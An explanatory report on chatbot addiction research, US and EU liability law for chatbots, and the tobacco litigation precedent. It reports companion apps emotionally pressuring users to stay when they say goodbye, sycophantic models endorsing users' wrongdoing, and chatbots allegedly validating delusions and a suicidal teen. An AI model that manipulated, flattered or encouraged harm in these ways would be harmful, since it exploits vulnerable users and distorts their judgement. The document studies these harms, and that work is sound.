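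The benefits of chatbots are a good argument against banning them, but a weaker one against making them safer. A chatbot can help someone with a tax form and still refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. OpenAI's estimate that bad replies fell by 65% after an update suggests that a company can remove much of the danger while keeping the product available. Some safety measures do have drawbacks. A chatbot that ends every sad conversation with a telephone number might drive away people like the 30 Replika users, some of whom might then talk to nobody.

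## Can a chatbot be addictive in the way nicotine is?

Cigarettes kill so many people partly because smokers find it very hard to stop. Nicotine from inhaled smoke reaches the brain in under half a minute. It binds there to receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, and triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens the urge to smoke again. With regular smoking the receptors become less sensitive, so the smoker needs more nicotine for the same effect (*tolerance*). When the nicotine wears off, the smoker becomes irritable, anxious and restless (*withdrawal*) until the next cigarette brings relief. Withdrawal is usually worst in the first week and fades over about a month, though many people relapse long after that. About half of American smokers try to quit each year, and fewer than one in ten succeed.

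A chatbot delivers no drug, so it cannot be addictive by this route. But psychiatrists accept that people can become addicted to an activity.

### Addiction without a drug

The current American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, fully recognises only one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine symptoms within a year. The symptoms include betting larger sums to get the same excitement, restlessness when trying to cut down, and repeated failure to stop. The first two resemble tolerance and withdrawal, although gambling involves no substance.

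Whether gaming can be diagnosed as a disorder depends on which manual a doctor uses. The American manual lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research, and proposes a threshold of five symptoms out of nine. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gaming disorder as a full diagnosis. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists its three features: impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite harm. These do not include tolerance or withdrawal. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media or chatbot addiction.

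Researchers who study new technologies often use a looser set of criteria for addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. By his criteria, an addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes more and more time to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws the person back after attempts to quit.

### What might keep people talking

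Critics of companion chatbots usually blame their constant availability, their memory of earlier conversations and their human-like characters. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that this combination is new. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but cannot answer a reader, and early chatbots could answer but had no lasting history with anyone. Another attraction, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie", is that users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. The software around the chatbot can also pressure users to stay. In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

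In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warmer chatbot creates more attachment. They adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and sought a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

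In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign that "liking" and "wanting" had diverged, as also happens in addiction. Many long-term smokers, for example, crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy.

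The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something without being addicted to it. The trial is better evidence about design than about addiction. Appeal and attachment both peaked with moderately warm versions, while the warmest put people off. Giving the chatbot access to past conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it, so memory may matter less than critics assume, at least in the first month.

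### Messages at the moment of leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, ending each one with a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss or implied that leaving would hurt it. In a few, it described physically holding the user back.

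The rate at which the apps pressured departing users to stay was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. Flourish, which its maker presents as a wellness product, never did this. A company can therefore build a companion that lets users leave without pressure, though the audit could not show whether the other companies intended the pressure or their models learned it in training.

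De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep talking, and all five manipulative messages kept them longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing."

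| After the goodbye | Neutral reply | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 0.23 | 3.60 |
| Time spent | 16 seconds | 98 seconds |

The paper found that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, which amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Many were being polite. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

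In a further experiment, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This is evidence against calling the effect addiction, which develops with repeated use. De Freitas and colleagues say that the apps may not rely on the usual mechanisms of addiction. They liken the outcome to addiction because people stay longer than they meant to without enjoying it more. In a final study, messages that sounded needy or controlling made people more inclined to abandon the app, but "one more thing", the most effective message, did not, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it.

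### Agreement as a hook

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. The researchers gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and when the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the person's actions 51% of the time.

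Three experiments with 2,405 people compared flattering replies with disapproving ones. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves as being 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

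The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to that last answer, which participants gave after a single session. Intending to return is not in itself a sign of addiction, since people also say they will return to a good restaurant. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from participants' dislike of a chatbot that told them they were wrong. The evidence for an effect on judgement is stronger than the evidence for dependence. Persuading people that a quarrel was someone else's fault is a harm that smoking does not cause.

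Training on users' ratings can make models more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that, and this flattery could help create dependence over time. Cigarette makers, by contrast, chose how much nicotine to put in their product.

### What people say about themselves

Most accounts of chatbot addiction come from people online who call themselves addicted. Namvarpour and colleagues searched 895,600 Reddit posts for words about attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to pick out the 3,930 that teenagers had probably written. Some of the writers had given up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One described a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. One felt guilty towards a chatbot for being interested in someone at school, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. Others had used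 chatbots to try out different pronouns or to rehearse telling a crush how they felt.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Their themes cover 1,185 posts, and the largest, at 39%, was difficulty controlling use, including relapse and recovery. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot.

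Shen and colleagues studied 334 posts and comments and found three patterns. Some people were absorbed in roleplay, some in a relationship with a companion, and some in endless questions and answers. Symptoms such as conflict and relapse matched those on Griffiths' list.

Posts like these are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop, and they suggest which features researchers should test. They cannot show how common the problem is, because a forum called r/ChatbotAddiction will be full of posts about chatbot addiction whether the problem is common or rare. The posts match Griffiths' list partly because Shen and colleagues chose their forums by looking for posts that fitted his definition. Namvarpour and colleagues could only infer age, and their classifier missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts in a test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether chatbots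 cause the distress, help people cope with it or make an existing problem worse.

### The case for calling it a habit

Some researchers think the word "addiction" is itself harmful. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood studied this among Instagram users. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18% of 380 American adults at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think the news media may explain the gap. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that used "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

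They then ran an experiment with 824 daily users. According to Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025), one group read that their Instagram use might be addictive before answering questions about it, while the other answered first. The group that read about addiction first felt less in control and blamed themselves more. Anderson and Wood argue that people who believe they are addicted may give up trying to change, even though most could break the habit by turning off notifications or moving the app off the home screen.

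The experiment recorded how people felt, not how much they used Instagram afterwards. The group that read about addiction also had a stronger desire to cut down, so the label might motivate some people and discourage others. The users in the first study were 44 years old on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María called for a repeat with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón, another psychologist quoted there, said that clinics see very serious cases, some involving failure at school.

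Habit may also explain chatbot use less well than Instagram use. A person can open a feed dozens of times a day without thinking, but has to keep writing to sustain a two-hour conversation with a chatbot.

Even if most heavy use is a habit, it can do damage. Martín-María notes that psychologists generally regard a behaviour as a problem when it causes suffering or disrupts daily life. A teenager who sleeps four hours a night because of a chatbot is worse off whatever the diagnosis. Tobacco is a precedent, since American cigarette packets carried health warnings from 1966, although the 1964 committee had classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction and the Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988.

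The label "addictive" matters when companies argue that informed users chose to take the risk, because that defence is much weaker if the users have tried to stop and can't. A jury has found that social media platforms were designed to be addictive, but that finding does not show how many users are addicted.

### Telling attachment, habit and addiction apart

A person who is attached to a chatbot cares about a particular character and misses it. A person with a habit opens the app automatically in response to a cue such as boredom or a notification. A person with an addiction keeps returning despite serious harm and despite trying to stop. The three can overlap, as habit and addiction do in smokers who always light up with coffee, but researchers would expect different results from each if they changed the conditions.

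| Test | Attachment | Habit | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off notifications and hide the app | Little change | Use falls | Use falls briefly, then recovers |
| Replace the character with an equally capable one | Distress, and a search for the old character | Little change | Use continues if the new one gives the same relief |
| Block access for a month | Sadness about one character | Brief reaching for the phone | Craving and irritability, then a return to heavy use |
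| Ask the user to cut down because of harm | Possible, with regret | Possible once the prompts are gone | Repeated failure |

Nobody has run this set of tests on heavy chatbot users. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but their participants, like those in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, mostly talked for only a few minutes a day. A better trial would recruit people who already spend hours a day with a chatbot, randomly assign some to stop for a month, and compare their sleep, mood and cravings each week with those of people who kept using it. It would need clinical supervision, because some participants may rely on the chatbot to cope.

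Companies already have records of how many people delete a companion account and how many later come back. If companies also asked users at deletion whether they were trying to stop, those records would give a quit rate for chatbots to compare with the one for cigarettes.

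## Is a chatbot a product or a form of speech?

Designing a chatbot to be hard to leave matters in court only if an injured user can sue over the design. In the United States, this depends partly on whether judges see a chatbot's replies as the output of a machine or as something closer to the words in a book, which the First Amendment protects.

### Mushrooms, a school shooting and a ban on games

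Two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the book's American publisher, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claim. The court treated a book's paper and binding as a product, so a publisher could be liable if toxic glue injured a reader. It did not treat the book's ideas and expression as a product, because people would hesitate to publish if they had to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been.

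In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products after pilots relied on faulty ones and crashed. It said that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot is software, but its makers designed it to produce sentences, so lawyers on both sides can cite *Winter* in support of their arguments.

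In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three pupils killed by a 14-year-old in a 1997 school shooting in Kentucky sued the makers of violent video games he had played, a film he had seen and websites he had visited. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting. It also ruled that the cassettes and cartridges were products but the ideas they carried were not. Judges have rejected similar claims over the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* and the video game *Mortal Kombat*.

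Legislatures can change the injury law that *Winter* and *James* mainly concern, but they are bound by the Constitution, which was at issue in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. California had relied on studies linking violent games with aggression, but the Court found that they showed a correlation and did not prove that the games caused it. If chatbots had the same protection as games, a law that restricted them for everyone because daily users report more depression would probably fail for the same reason.

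### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024, he asked the character what it would say if he could "come home right now". It answered "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

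His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. These facts come from Garcia's complaint, which the judge had to assume was true when ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss the case. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' speech, and that courts had dismissed similar suits over music, films, television and games. It compared its characters to the non-player characters in a video game, which also talk to the player.

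In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in May 2025 that the company could rely on its users' rights. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, but sellers can sometimes defend the rights of their customers. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men it barred from buying her beer.

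The company still had to show that the replies were speech. Conway thought it had listed resemblances to games without explaining them, when the question was how a chatbot resembles a protected medium. She turned to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide which posts to remove as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to such a system's decision than to a human editor's, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at this stage. She could have reached a different conclusion after seeing evidence about how the replies were generated.

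She then had to decide whether the app was a product. The companies called it a service. Florida's strict liability law does not define "product", and its standard examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim against Lyft by a man hit by one of its drivers, who was allegedly distracted by the app. That claim concerned the app's defects rather than any ideas in it.

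Conway divided Garcia's complaints the same way. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users screen out indecent material. She held that Character.AI was a product only where Garcia's claims arose from design defects and not from ideas or expressions within the app.

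Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning is weak, because almost any complaint about words can be restated in this way. A frightening film may reach a child only because the cinema did not check ages, but that does not make the film a defective product. Garcia's lawyers had a better argument in the cases on car crashes, where a carmaker can owe compensation for a weak door that contributed to an injury, even though another driver caused the collision.

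The judge also let Garcia argue that the company had been negligent, had failed to warn her, and had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), Garcia could also pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, because Google had supplied technology that the app ran on. The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

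The Tech Justice Law Project, on the plaintiffs' side, called the decision historic in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, but also thought it possible that such suits could destroy the AI industry.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the company appeal immediately. On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). They settled before a jury had decided whether the design was defective or an appeals court had decided whether the replies were speech. Lawyers still cite Conway's order, but other judges do not have to follow it.

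### Who is speaking, and who is listening?

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, had supported the request for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about a new medium can shape the law for years. FIRE regards AI as another tool people use to express themselves. The comparison is imperfect, since someone who types a letter chooses its words, while nobody at Character.AI chose the words that Sewell read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that chatbot output can still reflect the choices of the people who build a chatbot and of those who write to it.

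Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, sees no human message in a chatbot's output. He told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025) that the technology is "purely a process of statistical correlation". Garcia's lawyers argued that output is speech only if a human intends to communicate something through it.

They cited the case of Blackie, a talking cat whose owners exhibited him on the streets of Augusta, Georgia, and objected to paying for a business licence. In 1983 an appeals court upheld the licence requirement and remarked that a cat is not a person with constitutional rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company called the precedent "misplaced". Conway agreed with the company that the test of intent comes from cases about conduct,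 such as burning a flag, but she thought that even ordinary words have to be expressive to count as speech.

Clay Calvert, who writes on media law for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that the lack of a human speaker hardly matters. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), he points out that Conway had already accepted that the case was about users' right to *receive* speech. Barrett's opinion concerned decisions about which of other people's posts to show or remove, so he thinks it was the wrong guide for a program that writes new text. Calvert also thinks *Brown* settles the question of interactivity, because the Court noted there that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had long been able to determine the plot.

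Listeners' rights are the best argument for the media view, because a reader can have an interest in a text whoever or whatever wrote it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The justices relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign governments that sent it.

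If users' First Amendment rights protect what a chatbot says, it is hard to decide where that protection should end. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law review, accepts that users' rights should count but asks whether the doctrine will end up covering "every product that happens to emit words". Satnavs give drivers spoken directions and pilots read charts, but courts can hold the makers of faulty charts liable.

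Defenders of the media view also worry about censorship. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that without constitutional protection a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that officials would use chatbots to rewrite history. These are good reasons not to rule that chatbot output is *never* speech. They are much weaker reasons to block a lawsuit over a missing age check, because requiring one favours no opinion.

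Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, doubts that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart, because most great literature also manipulates its readers' emotions. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and Volokh does not want juries to decide whether that was reasonable or to hold authors liable for what a tiny fraction of their audience does.

But a chatbot answers one person, who may just have said that he wants to die, whereas Shakespeare wrote the same play for everybody. Choose-your-own-adventure writers also wrote every page in advance. Volokh's point about the tiny fraction of people harmed is persuasive for authors but not in product law, where a danger to very few people can still make a design defective if it is serious and cheap to remove.

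Even if a chatbot's reply is speech, it may not be protected. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes that the First Amendment does not protect incitement or threats, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the free-speech defence of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and upheld her manslaughter conviction. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on assisting suicide while striking down the parts of the law that banned advising or encouraging it.

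### Can a design claim avoid the words?

Calvert thinks such cases are really about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, and that talk of defective design disguises this. His objection is stronger for some alleged defects than for others.

| Alleged defect | Could jurors judge it without judging what the chatbot wrote? | What a fix would change |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Who can use the app |
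| Persistent memory | Mostly | What the company stores and feeds back |
| Human mannerisms, such as "Uhm" | Partly | The style of the replies |
| Sycophancy | Partly | How readily the chatbot agrees |
| Remarks that encourage suicide | No | The content of the replies |

Human mannerisms are hard to classify as either product design or speech. Conway counted them as design, but the examples in Garcia's complaint include stuttering and sounds such as "Mmmmmm", which are part of the text. Novelists use the same devices to make characters seem nervous.

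Persistent memory is easier to separate from what a chatbot says. The plaintiffs in the California cases against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT "stockpiled intimate personal details" and that this helped make users dependent on it. Garcia (2025) complained in testimony to the US Senate that such memory captures a psychiatric profile of children. A company could switch memory off for children or erase it after a week, and neither change would depend on what users talked about.

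The details a chatbot stores harm nobody until it uses them in a reply, so the plaintiffs would still have to show jurors the conversations. That would not make the claim one about ideas, just as using a driver's text messages to prove that he was not watching the road does not punish him for what he wrote.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family and friends were trying to kill him. Jurors who call that a defect are saying that ChatGPT should have given him a different answer. Volokh's concern applies here, since a rule against agreeing too much is partly a rule about what kind of conversation adults may have, and people also buy horoscopes and self-help books that tell them what they want to hear.

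The plaintiffs can reply that a bathroom scale is broken if it always shows the weight its owner hopes for. Researchers could test a chatbot by describing the same quarrel to it twice, once from each side. If it tells both people that they were entirely in the right, at least one answer is wrong, and nobody has to decide which. The complaint would be that the chatbot's answer depends on who is asking, and the same test would work for quarrels about politics or money. A judge would probably be more willing to hear a claim about a training method that rewards agreement than one about a single flattering message.

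Of these two alleged defects, sycophancy is the better documented. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies made people surer that they were in the right. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no difference to how engaging people found a chatbot, although the trial did not test whether memory worsens delusions. Lawyers may therefore find it harder to prove that memory is harmful, even though it is easier to describe as a design defect.

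Another obstacle is that even developers cannot explain why a model chooses particular words. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on this point and suggests that standard design-defect arguments may not fit. If nobody can find the part that failed, it is hard to say which safer part should have replaced it.

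Plaintiffs may not need to look inside the model, though. Liao and colleagues ran the same tests on rival chatbots and found wide gaps between them, which is evidence that a safer design was feasible. The companies' argument that their models are opaque could also weaken their First Amendment defense, because the less they can explain why their chatbot wrote something, the harder it is to present the reply as their own expression.

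### Why Section 230 fits poorly

Social media companies have often defeated lawsuits with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Under the law, nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

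Unlike a platform that hosts a cruel comment someone else wrote, ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI seems to be responsible for creating them at least in part. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI that generates poetry goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. In *Bouck*, an advertising case, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). That was an early ruling, and other courts need not follow it.

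The defence is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page, because the words come from someone else and the company is acting much like a search engine. Character.AI could also point out that users create many of its characters. Garcia's lawyers argued that these custom characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

The two defenses also conflict. A company that claims Section 230 immunity has to argue that someone else supplied the words, while one that claims First Amendment protection for its own speech has to argue that the words express its own choices. A company can avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to listen instead. The plaintiffs have less of a problem, because a company can be responsible for creating "information" under Section 230 even if no human meant anything by it.

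By October 2025 no company had used Section 230 as a defense in the chatbot cases, according to Bloomberg Government. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims about a system's design to survive a Section 230 defense more often than claims about publishing other people's content. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to base their claims on design features such as memory and age checks rather than on particular messages.

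### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of private suits is in California. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered 12 lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died by suicide, and others are users who say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people of the risks. OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died, opposed it.

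The judge paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, which also delayed arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound. The number of suits has since grown to about two dozen, Swift (2026) reported from a 24 July hearing in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to the same report.

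Despite the title of the proceeding, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". The distinction between a product and a service matters particularly in California, where the maker of a product may have to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. He bases this on a 1984 California case about sales tax on programs supplied on punch cards, which is a weak basis for deciding who pays when a chatbot contributes to a death.

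The estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, is suing in the California state proceeding over her killing, and Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state courts had finished. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known about the danger to other people but not the danger to the user, or the reverse. The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

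Soelberg's estate also claims that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions. This claim relies on the consumer-expectations test, which suits products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. Jurors may have a clearer idea of what a chatbot should say to a paranoid man than of how a wheel assembly should behave in a crash. But many people know that chatbots flatter, and the test is harder to meet when a danger is widely known.

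Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and gave him information he used to plan the attack, including when the campus would be busiest. She says it should have alerted a human. She also argues that ChatGPT is a product, citing OpenAI's own descriptions of it as one.

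OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the planned attack and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped it. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

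OpenAI's argument resembles the one that succeeded in *James*, which also followed a school shooting. But the game makers in that case never heard from the boy who played their games, whereas ChatGPT received the gunman's messages. If he described his plans in them, the jury could ask what OpenAI's systems should have detected. Automated monitoring may miss such messages among hundreds of millions of users, and a duty to report suspicious conversations would also get many harmless people reported to the police.

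Plaintiffs do not always have to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a form of speech. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account blocked because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge agreed and told OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. A claim that a company ignored a warning about a particular person concerns the company's own conduct, so it would make sense even if a chatbot were a form of speech.

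### The European answer

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, so claimants in France or Germany will not have to argue that a chatbot is one, as lawyers disputed in Florida. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would similarly apply product liability law to AI systems. Congress can classify chatbots as products, but it cannot remove any First Amendment protection their replies have.

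The European rule does not fully remove the problem either. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case much like the one about the mushroom guide. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical newspaper.

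A chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is likewise only information. Claimants can answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's horseradish advice, while a chatbot's software generates its replies, so a bad reply is a malfunction of the product. The directive gives them some support, since it requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. European law also protects free expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary to protect health, so the argument there is likely to focus more on whether the software was defective than on whether its words were speech.

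## Has the legal strategy used against tobacco companies worked against technology companies?

State attorneys general can sue a company for lying about the safety of its chatbot without first settling whether a chatbot is a product or a form of speech. Governments won their largest cases against cigarette makers partly by making the same accusation, after individual smokers had lost in court for 40 years.

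### How the tobacco companies lost

In December 1953, after researchers produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at a New York hotel and hired a public relations firm. A few weeks later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and promised to pay for research into the question.

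Smokers began suing in 1954. Over the next four decades they brought more than 800 cases and won only two verdicts, and appeals courts overturned both. The companies first argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Later they argued that science had not proved it, and that smokers had known about it all along because packets had carried warnings since 1966. Those two later arguments are hard to reconcile, but jurors who blamed the smoker could side with the companies anyway. The companies also made every case ruinously expensive. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds explained that the company won by making the other side spend all its money.

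Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for about 40 years, sued three cigarette companies and died of lung cancer before the trial. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages awarded against a cigarette company over a smoker's death, although it put 80% of the responsibility for her illness on her. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on warning labels blocked many failure-to-warn claims but not claims of fraud. The family's lawyers, who had spent millions, dropped the case.

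Internal documents then gave plaintiffs the evidence of fraud that they had lacked. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The following month a box of papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. A paralegal had copied them while working for the company's lawyers. In 1963 the company's general counsel wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In a 1969 memo on how to answer the evidence against smoking, an executive wrote "Doubt is our product".

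Also in May 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry. It wanted the companies to repay what it had spent on treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not work against this claim because the state was seeking to recover its own costs. The state also did not have to prove what had made each patient ill, because it could use smokers' higher rates of disease to estimate what share of the bill was due to smoking.

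Nearly every other state followed. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a total of about $40 billion, and Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of documents. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 states signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with the four largest cigarette makers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing after that and adjusted each year for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters, billboards and branded clothing, and to stop marketing to young people. They had to close the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of the "Frank Statement", put their documents online and fund a foundation to discourage smoking.

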